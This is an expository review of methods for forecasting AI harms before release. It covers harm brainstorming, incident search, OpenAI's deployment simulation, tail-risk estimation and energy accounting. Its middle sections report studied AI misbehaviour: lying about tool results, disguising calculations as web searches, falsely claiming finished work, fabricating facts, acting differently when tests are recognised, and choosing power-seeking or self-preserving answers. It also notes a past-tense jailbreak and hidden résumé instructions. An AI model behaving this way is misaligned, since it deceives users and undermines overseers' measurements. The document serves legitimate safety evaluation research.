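Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one hears. Someone who has just read about a misjudged construction worker may then list several similar harms. Zhao and colleagues used open questions in the discussion, such as "What could go wrong?", to avoid steering people towards set conclusions. One participant had been unable to think of risks until the story drew attention to what people usually ignore. However, the AI experts in the discussion also talked about harms, and the variety score does not separate a participant's own ideas from those picked up in the discussion. A simple precaution is to have people write down the harms they think of before they see any suggestions.

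For the simulated participants, a language model answered as 150 invented people, such as "Amira, a 32-year-old Arab woman with a background in nursing". Zhao and colleagues treat the results as preliminary support for the human study, because variety increased in the same order across the three conditions. But the simulated participants were less varied than the real ones in every condition, even though there were more than three times as many. A single model may produce a limited range of ideas even when it answers as many different people.

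This is a strong reason not to replace real applicants with simulated ones. A simulation can help researchers find confusing questions before they recruit anyone, but a hospital should ask nurses directly to learn what worries them.

### Searching past incidents

People can also name generic harms. One participant in the RiskLens study began with "bias, misinformation, and job displacement", which would fit almost any AI product. Looking at real incidents made the participant reconsider how serious the risks were.

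RiskLens searches 2,034 incidents from a public database for those most relevant to a new product. GPT-4o, a language model, first describes the product and every incident using the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. The program then calculates a relevance score:

score = σ(Σ βᵢmᵢ + β_text × similarity + b)

Each mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature i and 0 if they don't. The weight βᵢ is how much that match counts, "similarity" measures how alike the two descriptions are, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Technology type had the largest weight of the eight features (1.18), followed by field of use (1.06). For the nurse-hiring tool, an incident in which a language model misjudged job applicants would match on both of these features. The user sees the top five incidents, with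 generated scenarios, risk ratings and suggested safeguards.

Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a simpler method that uses only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o was not told which method had chosen which incidents, and it rated those from RiskLens as more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%) across 50 products. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method found one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge.

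The evaluation is somewhat circular, because GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 examples from which RiskLens learned what counts as relevant. Tang and colleagues checked 50 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. That helps, but one author made the judgments and another verified them, so it would be better if outsiders repeated the check.

The researchers also tried RiskLens on a "future holdout" of 150 products from a twenty-month period, collected after they had built it. GPT-4o again judged relevance, and RiskLens won 85.3% of the comparisons. This suggests that the method still works for newer products, but it was not a test of forecasting, because the researchers did not check whether any of those products went on to cause the harms in the recommended incidents.

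In the user study, 21 people with AI experience drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including completeness and clarity. The study had no control group, and people who spend an hour or two on a problem may well prefer their second attempt whatever tool they use. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot credit the improvement to the recommendations alone.

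The participants' criticisms revealed more than their ratings. They wanted to know about vulnerable groups, the law in each country and the safeguards a product already had. The researchers added 13 features in response, and the new version beat the simpler method in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%. They also changed the judging criteria, so the rise doesn't reliably measure improvement.

### Putting numbers on a story

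A search of past incidents cannot find a harm that has never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. They propose that one group write detailed stories about AI catastrophes, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. An agency would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the result and commission the next story.

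Carpenter and colleagues borrow the idea from a US terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. This detail lets insurers work out which buildings and workers they cover in the area. They also want stories to show which human or machine actions caused the disaster and what could have prevented it.

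The basic calculation multiplies the expected number of events per year, λ, by the average loss per event, ξ. Suppose underwriters expect a certain disaster once in 50 years, with a loss of $500 million. Then λ is 0.02 and the expected loss is $10 million a year. If an analyst who does not use the stories has probability π of thinking of the disaster, that analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ on average, or $7 million a year if π is 0.3.

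But that shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, and nobody knows the true figure. If the underwriters are far too pessimistic, the analyst who ignored them may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero, which seems optimistic for events that nobody has seen. They also accept that a group with a long list of imagined disasters may become overconfident about the ones it has not imagined. Their case rests on a mathematical model, so it is still unclear how well real underwriters would do.

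The method suits catastrophes with large financial losses. It could estimate the cost of a lawsuit against the hospital, but it is much less suited to the nurse's months of unexplained rejections.

### Rewriting a story under a new policy

Scenarios can also help people compare remedies. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite stories about harm as if certain policies were in force. They used three stories for each of three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalist media. A model then rated how severe the harm was and how many people it affected, both before and after the rewrite.

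They scored each set of policies as

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm according to the model's ratings, C is the cost estimated by the researchers, and D is public support from the 2025 survey. A policymaker can set the weights α, β and γ to decide how much each part matters. The survey produced 31 proposals against political manipulation, which can be combined into more than two billion possible sets. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines high-scoring sets and makes small random changes to them.

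When all criteria had equal weight, the search usually chose one or two cheap and popular policies, and severity fell by an average of 1.28 points on a five-point scale. When only harm reduction counted, it chose about 11 policies and severity fell by 1.76 points. These sets often included policies the researchers had ruled out as unworkable, such as a law against using AI to misrepresent the facts.

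Barnett and colleagues stress that the ratings reflect perceived harm reduction, not actual reduction. A model told that a policy exists will probably write a story in which the policy works, so a rule that companies ignore could look as good as one they follow. The researchers intend the method for an early stage, when policymakers are choosing a few options to evaluate properly, and they say it should never replace the people who decide.

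The researchers compared the model's ratings with those of 109 people in the United States. Across 18 stories, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.79 for severity and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, in a larger set of stories from earlier work, individual raters hardly agreed with one another (the reliability score was 0.07). A model can match the average of such ratings without reflecting any particular person's view. The researchers found no consistent differences by gender, race or age, but they caution that language models are better at reproducing average views than those of marginalised groups. If a hiring tool shuts out a few Deaf applicants, an average rating could easily make the harm look minor.

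### Checking whether imagined harms occur

A direct test would be to save the list of imagined harms before release and compare it with the harms people report afterwards. Researchers could count how many reported harms the forecasters had missed and how many listed harms were reported.

The second is harder to interpret. A harm on the list may never appear because the developer read the list and fixed the problem, or it may happen without anyone noticing. The nurse who trained abroad sees only a rejection, so she has no way to report that the model misread a qualification.

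Tang and colleagues have some of the material for such a test. Their collection includes product descriptions from 2023 and 2024 and incidents up to June 2026, so they could find products that later appeared in an incident report and check whether RiskLens would have recommended a similar case beforehand. There may be few matches, since many of the products are small and a public database contains only documented incidents. Even a few dozen matches would be better evidence about forecasting than another round of relevance ratings.

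For now, a list of imagined harms is best used as a list of things to test. A long and varied list is worth having because checking a few extra résumés takes little effort, while missing a problem could shut out qualified nurses for a year. But the number of people who mention a harm is a poor guide to how often it will happen, and a developer who tests only the most frequently suggested harms could miss rare and serious ones.

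## Estimating how often a harm will occur after release

After listing possible harms, a developer still needs to estimate how often each one will happen. The developer can do this by testing the system and counting the failures, but a system that never fails in a small test could still fail thousands of times after release.

Suppose the developer of the applicant-ranking tool runs it on 1,000 typical résumés and it misreads none. If the tool's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. So at 95% confidence, the tool could still misread up to about 3,000 résumés per million. The upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 3 per million takes a million such trials.

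This arithmetic also assumes that the test résumés are like the ones employers will actually process, and often they are not.

### Why test results and real use differ

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this difference the "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They attribute it partly to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to, for example because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Even a good score on a sound benchmark does not reliably predict how a model will behave with real users. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but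 their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Testers also cannot foresee everything people will type. Researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. And some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring study could usually do.

Developers often test AI systems with difficult prompts, because easy ones rarely cause failures. Like red teaming, these tests can reveal a possible failure and help a developer fix it. But developers cannot use them to estimate how common the failure will be, because nobody knows how often users will send such prompts.

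### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to close the gap by testing new models on conversations that people really had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. (They work at OpenAI, so this is the company's evaluation of its own method.) It has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with its current model, strips out identifying details, and keeps each conversation only up to that message.
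2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour it tracks, the developer fixes a set of grading instructions. A language model follows them and counts how often the behaviour occurs, and that share is the forecast of its prevalence after release.
5. After release, the developer applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the result with the forecast.

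The developer of the ranking tool could do much the same by running last month's applications through a new model and checking how often it misreads a qualification, without affecting who gets an interview.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers excluded business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files.

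The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. They then improved the simulation and froze a new set of forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the real rates. These final forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### What the simulation got right

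When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests use hard prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave, and cover only nine of the behaviours. On those nine, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts were right in 7 (54%).

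Three of the hard prompts' six misses came from a single behaviour, support for extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so the tests showed no change, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. This is fair, since a test that every model passes can't detect a change. Without extremism, the gap is narrower, at nine out of ten against seven out of ten for the hard prompts. Including the smaller changes also narrows it, to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

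The simulation also estimates how often a harm will occur, which hard prompts do not do directly. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, for example, a forecast with that error would be about 6.7 or 15.

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classified almost 100% of traditional tests correctly, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

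### What it got wrong

The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" is OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
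| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are impressive, especially the one for lying about tools, where the rate tripled. The last three would have misled anyone who relied on them. Calculator hacking was about 21 times as common as the simulation had predicted, and its rate rose when the simulation had predicted a fall. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate for all three.

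Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this no-change assumption overall, and the results do not support that. They scored each forecast p with

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of times the behaviour occurred in N replies, and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the test of whether it was better).

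Excluding fabricated facts from that average would have put the simulation ahead. An earlier analysis put it slightly ahead even with them included, but the researchers then discovered that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Because the result is this sensitive to one behaviour out of 20, it is too early to say that either approach is better overall.

The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold with GPT-5.4, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Large changes arguably matter most, but a developer does not know before release which rates will change a lot, so it cannot trust the simulation only for those.

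The comparison with hard prompts is also less settled than the 92% suggests. The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately for six of the nine behaviours both methods covered. The average difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation. The forecasts made before release were not significantly more accurate than either alternative.

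### Where the errors came from

To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference between the replayed and real rates, apart from chance, had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of people asking different things.

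The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the environment's errors arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have fixed this. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The fix would still have to be tested on another release.

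Tools are a harder problem because an AI agent that writes code may open files, run programs and send requests over the internet hundreds of times in one task. The files and websites have often changed since the original conversation. The developer cannot simply test an unreleased model on live systems, because it could leak data or break something.

OpenAI addresses this by having another language model simulate the tools' responses. Its researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the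 extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the model had it.

A simulation that looks real may still produce the wrong rates of misbehaviour. However, when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4's coding work with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were close to the real ones. They also forecast the rates for GPT-5.5, but did not report how accurate those forecasts were.

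### Failures too rare for the simulation

OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. If people held a billion conversations a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times a day.

A new kind of misbehaviour has to appear more than once to be found, because the audit may not notice a single instance. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They found no new kinds of misbehaviour and, on that assumption, could rule out any that occurred at rates above roughly 3 per 100,000. The assumption has little support, because the researchers have only one case in which they found that an audit of simulated conversations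 would have caught a new misbehaviour before release. That case was calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1.

### A version for outsiders

Regulators and independent researchers do not have millions of private ChatGPT conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free access to older models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through newer models. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

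The errors varied widely between behaviours, which the average does not show. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked separately at six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is not surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short (in 3% of the sample, the user only said hello) and few involve such tasks.

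An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot produces hateful replies. The dataset would be of little use for auditing an agent that screens job applicants, which would require recent applications. Employers and developers hold those applications and have good privacy reasons not to publish them.

### Forecasting the worst query

Some failures are serious enough that a developer needs to worry about them even if they never appear in a simulation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures from near misses.

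A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a good answer 999 times and a bad one once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour each time it is asked, which is 0.001 in this example. A developer who asks each query only once will probably see nothing wrong. But if some queries have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, the developer may be able to use the pattern among the highest ones to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

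Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier query. They then look at S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share often falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. This is roughly the score of the worst query among n. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

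log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, rearranging gives the forecast:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print this formula with −b instead of +b. The minus sign does not follow from the line before it and appears to be a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the formula with the plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

Take a harmless behaviour, such as a résumé tool writing its summary in the wrong language. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.01. Using natural logarithms, the scores are −1.93 and −1.53, and the line through them has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q is about −0.72. Converting back with p = exp(−exp(−Q)) gives about 0.13. (With the misprinted sign, the answer would be 0.99.)

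In this example, −log p shrinks by a factor of 1.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |

The last two rows are forecasts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores instead of two points.

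The total risk depends on every query, not just the worst one. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

### How well tail forecasts work

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, mainly with queries that tried to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumes all the scores follow a bell curve, was typically off by a factor of about 250. Most of the probabilities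 were tiny, so even large relative errors were usually small in absolute terms.

The direction of an error also matters for safety. The simpler method's estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. The tail method was also fairly accurate at predicting whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers in multiple-choice scenarios, with an average error of 0.05 in the predicted probability.

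But these tests were easier than real use in some ways. A single instruction generated all the queries for each substance, so the small and large sets contained the same kinds of question. Most experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, though a harmful answer can take many forms. Even the largest sets were small compared with the billions of queries a popular chatbot receives.

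Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real WildChat messages labeled "toxic", forecasting the chance that a model would start its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one example by a factor of more than 60.

Their explanation is that a small test set may lack some rare kind of query. Suppose one résumé in 50,000 contains hidden instructions to the ranking tool. A test of 1,000 résumés will probably contain none, and the line through the highest scores will describe only ordinary résumés, however carefully it is fitted. The line can also bend, which raises or lowers the forecast.

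Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to predict. In an artificial game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. The training could also make a model more predictable by making it fail more often. When the researchers left out their safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

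### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

Forecasting rare harms requires accurate estimates of how likely each query is to elicit a harmful answer, and measuring a small probability by repeated sampling takes thousands of answers per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking one answer per query can greatly understate how many queries can elicit harm. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

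One shortcut, known as importance sampling, is to alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. A harmful answer that is 500 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as 1/500 of an answer. If 25 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful and each has that weight, the estimate for the original model is 25/500 × 1/500, or 0.0001. This technique matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial systems rarely have.

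Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in a request's wording greatly affect the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model write 25 versions of each request without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who tests only one wording could misjudge the risk by a factor of more than 100,000.

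They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, the random split put wordings of the same question in both groups, which made prediction easier than it would be with new questions.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events using only a model's replies. The method breaks a rare event into steps that are easier to measure. If one prompt in ten causes a long reply, and one in ten of those causes an extremely long one, the chance of an extremely long reply is 1 in 100. With more steps, the method can estimate much smaller probabilities from a few hundred replies. But the prompts come from an artificial mathematical distribution, not from users. Eshra and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing models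 under the same conditions, but don't estimate how common a behavior is in actual use.

The best estimate also depends on the decision it will inform. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways of estimating how often small models produce very rare outputs. Their own method usually did better when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, a method that tends to overestimate could do better. A developer deciding whether to release a medical chatbot would probably prefer the method that overestimates, but would lose time to false alarms if it used that method to decide which of fifty minor faults to fix first.

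### What a rate leaves out

Williams and colleagues graded replies from GPT-5.4 and found disallowed sexual content involving minors in 12.3 of every 100,000. They found calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search, in 35.2 of every 100,000. Ranking the two by rate alone would make calculator hacking look nearly three times as important, so a developer also has to judge how severe each harm is, which sampling can't measure.

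An average rate can also hide who is harmed. Suppose the ranking tool misreads 0.1% of 100,000 applications. If all 100 mistakes fall on the 200 nurses who trained in one country, half of those nurses are affected. None of OpenAI's 20 behaviours covers unequal treatment, and a grader who reads one reply at a time could hardly detect it, because detecting it requires comparing how the system treats different people. The researchers also left out conversations that reach OpenAI's models through other companies' software, and an employer's hiring tool would probably use the models that way.

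Some harms build up over months without any single reply being clearly bad. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability, and its examples include software developers whose skills decline. Every answer those developers receive might be correct. Emotional reliance is similar, because a comforting reply that is harmless once may be harmful as part of a daily habit. OpenAI tracks replies that encourage reliance, and GPT-5.4's rate was three times the forecast. But even an accurate forecast of that rate would not show how many people had become dependent.

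People also use a system differently once it can do more, and old conversations do not contain requests that nobody had thought of making. For the GPT-5.4 forecast, the replayed conversations dated from December 2025 and January 2026, and the real ones from 12 to 26 March. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than they did between models. A forecast that was right for those two weeks could be wrong by the summer, and a developer would find out only by continuing to measure the rates.

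## Forecasting energy use, water use and other ecological harm

The ecological harm from an AI system is hard to predict because people keep finding new uses for AI and developers publish little about its energy use. The harm also depends on where the electricity comes from and who lives nearby.

### The calculation

The basic forecast has four steps:

1. Multiply the expected number of uses by the energy per use.
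2. Add the energy for training and the rest of development.
3. Multiply the total by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and add the emissions from making the hardware.
4. Estimate the water use from the site's cooling data, usually the litres that evaporate for each kWh the computers use.

The energy per use has to include cooling and other overhead. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, report a company average of 1.09 in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the footprint of commercial models, uses a US average of 1.45. At that average,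 the same computing takes a third more electricity than at Google.

If people send a chatbot one billion prompts a day and each uses 0.3 watt-hours (Wh), the total is 300 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day, or 12.5 megawatts (MW) on average. At the US average carbon intensity of about 341 grams per kWh, this would produce about 102 tonnes of emissions a day. At Google's average rates, cooling would evaporate about 317,000 litres of water a day, an eighth of an Olympic swimming pool.

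This example covers only running the model. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's effects from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. For AI, each answer's share of the effects of development depends on how many answers the model goes on to produce. Suppose development emits 20,000 tonnes. Over 10 billion answers, that is 2 grams each, about 20 times the emissions from the electricity in the example, but over a trillion answers it is 0.02 grams each.

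Counting only the final training run would miss most of the computing used in development. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the final run made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at the three companies it examined. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used in development.

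### Long reasoning and agents

An AI agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task, and each time the model rereads the work so far. A forecaster can estimate the energy used by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated the energy per token separately for new input, stored input and output, then applied these rates to the logs of real coding sessions.

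In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy used by eight weeks of his personal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were stored text that the model reread. His best estimate was 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's figure for a chatbot prompt.

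The token counts are exact, but the energy per token is not public. Hausfather assumed that rereading a stored token takes 10% of the energy of processing a new one, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price for it. Different assumptions and methods gave 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. Hausfather is also a heavy user, whose median session used about 600 Wh, compared with 41 Wh for Couch's.

Sustainable AI Group found a smaller gap in energy use when it compared chat and agent sessions on the same model. A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one used over 100 times as much. The group measured more than 20 open models and used the results to estimate the energy use of closed ones.

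The table shows the effect of these differences at one billion prompts a day. It applies the 27-fold gap between sessions to individual prompts, which is only a rough approximation.

| Use | Energy per day | Average power | Emissions per day, average US grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chat, 0.3 Wh each | 300 MWh | 12.5 MW | 102 tonnes |
| 1% agent tasks at 27 times the energy | 378 MWh | 15.8 MW | 129 tonnes |
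| 1% agent tasks at 150 Wh | 1,797 MWh | 74.9 MW | 613 tonnes |
| All prompts with long reasoning, at 10 times the energy | 3,000 MWh | 125 MW | 1,023 tonnes |

A developer who knows the exact number of prompts could still underestimate total energy use by a factor of six if 1% of them turn out to be agent tasks like Hausfather's. For the applicant-ranking tool, scoring 300 résumés with one short prompt each would take about 90 Wh, while an agent that used 150 Wh to research each applicant would take 45 kWh, about as much as an average American household uses in a day and a half.

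### What Google, Mistral and OpenAI have published

Elsworth and colleagues measured the power used by the machines that serve Gemini, Google's chatbot, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The French developer Mistral AI commissioned a life-cycle assessment of its model Large 2 and described it in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave two numbers in a June 2025 blog post without explaining how the company had calculated them.

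| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median Gemini text prompt | Answer of 400 tokens | "Average" ChatGPT prompt |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given | 0.34 Wh |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | Not given |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL | 0.3 mL |
| Making the hardware | Included in emissions | Included | Not stated |
| Training | Left out | Left out of the figures per answer | Not stated |
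| Users' devices | Left out | Left out | Not stated |

Mistral's reported emissions are 38 times as high as Google's, partly because the two companies count electricity differently. Google uses market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean energy it buys and cuts Google's carbon intensity from 345 to 94 grams per kWh. Mistral uses location-based accounting, which reflects the local grid whatever the company buys. Location-based accounting would put a Gemini prompt's emissions at about 0.09 grams, three times Google's published figure. Mistral's figure would still be about 12 times as high, perhaps because of differences in the models, the length of the answers and the accounting for hardware.

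The water figures are even less comparable. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* points out that Google counts only water used at its data centres. This excludes water used at power stations. Mistral's assessment includes upstream effects such as server manufacture.

Google's 0.24 Wh is also unsuitable for the first step of the forecast, which needs the overall average energy per prompt, a figure Google did not publish. The 0.24 Wh is the average for whichever model serves the median prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few very demanding prompts would distort the overall average. That is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but a forecast of total energy use has to include the demanding prompts, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts will probably give too low a total.

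Mistral AI reported that Large 2 caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions, used 281,000 cubic metres of water, and depleted resources equivalent to 660 kg of antimony, a scarce element that serves as the standard unit. It lists these totals under training but describes them as "after 18 months of usage", so they seem to combine training and use. It published no energy figures, so nobody can recalculate the emissions for a different electricity grid. Mistral AI calls the study a first approximation, partly because there was no reliable data on the manufacture of AI chips.

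### Company reports and the law

Large technology companies also report their emissions for the whole business, usually without separating AI. Their totals also depend heavily on accounting choices. Microsoft and Google both followed the rules, but Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…* got much higher totals using location-based electricity and the full supply chain. Microsoft's 2024 emissions rose from the reported 15.5 million tonnes to 25.2 million, and Google's rose from 15.2 million to 23.4 million.

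OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no emissions by August 2026, according to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). A California law changed this in November by requiring about 2,500 large companies to report their direct emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy they buy (Scope 2). *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision* (Mirza, 2026) describes how a federal appeals court upheld this requirement just before the deadline but blocked a later one to report supply-chain emissions (Scope 3).

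The court's decision may matter more for AI developers than for most companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, and Raimonde and Maxwell report that the two companies could classify emissions from rented data centres as Scope 3. When Raimonde and Maxwell wrote, this classification would have delayed the figures by a year. Unless California wins an appeal, the classification could now keep the figures out of the reports altogether.

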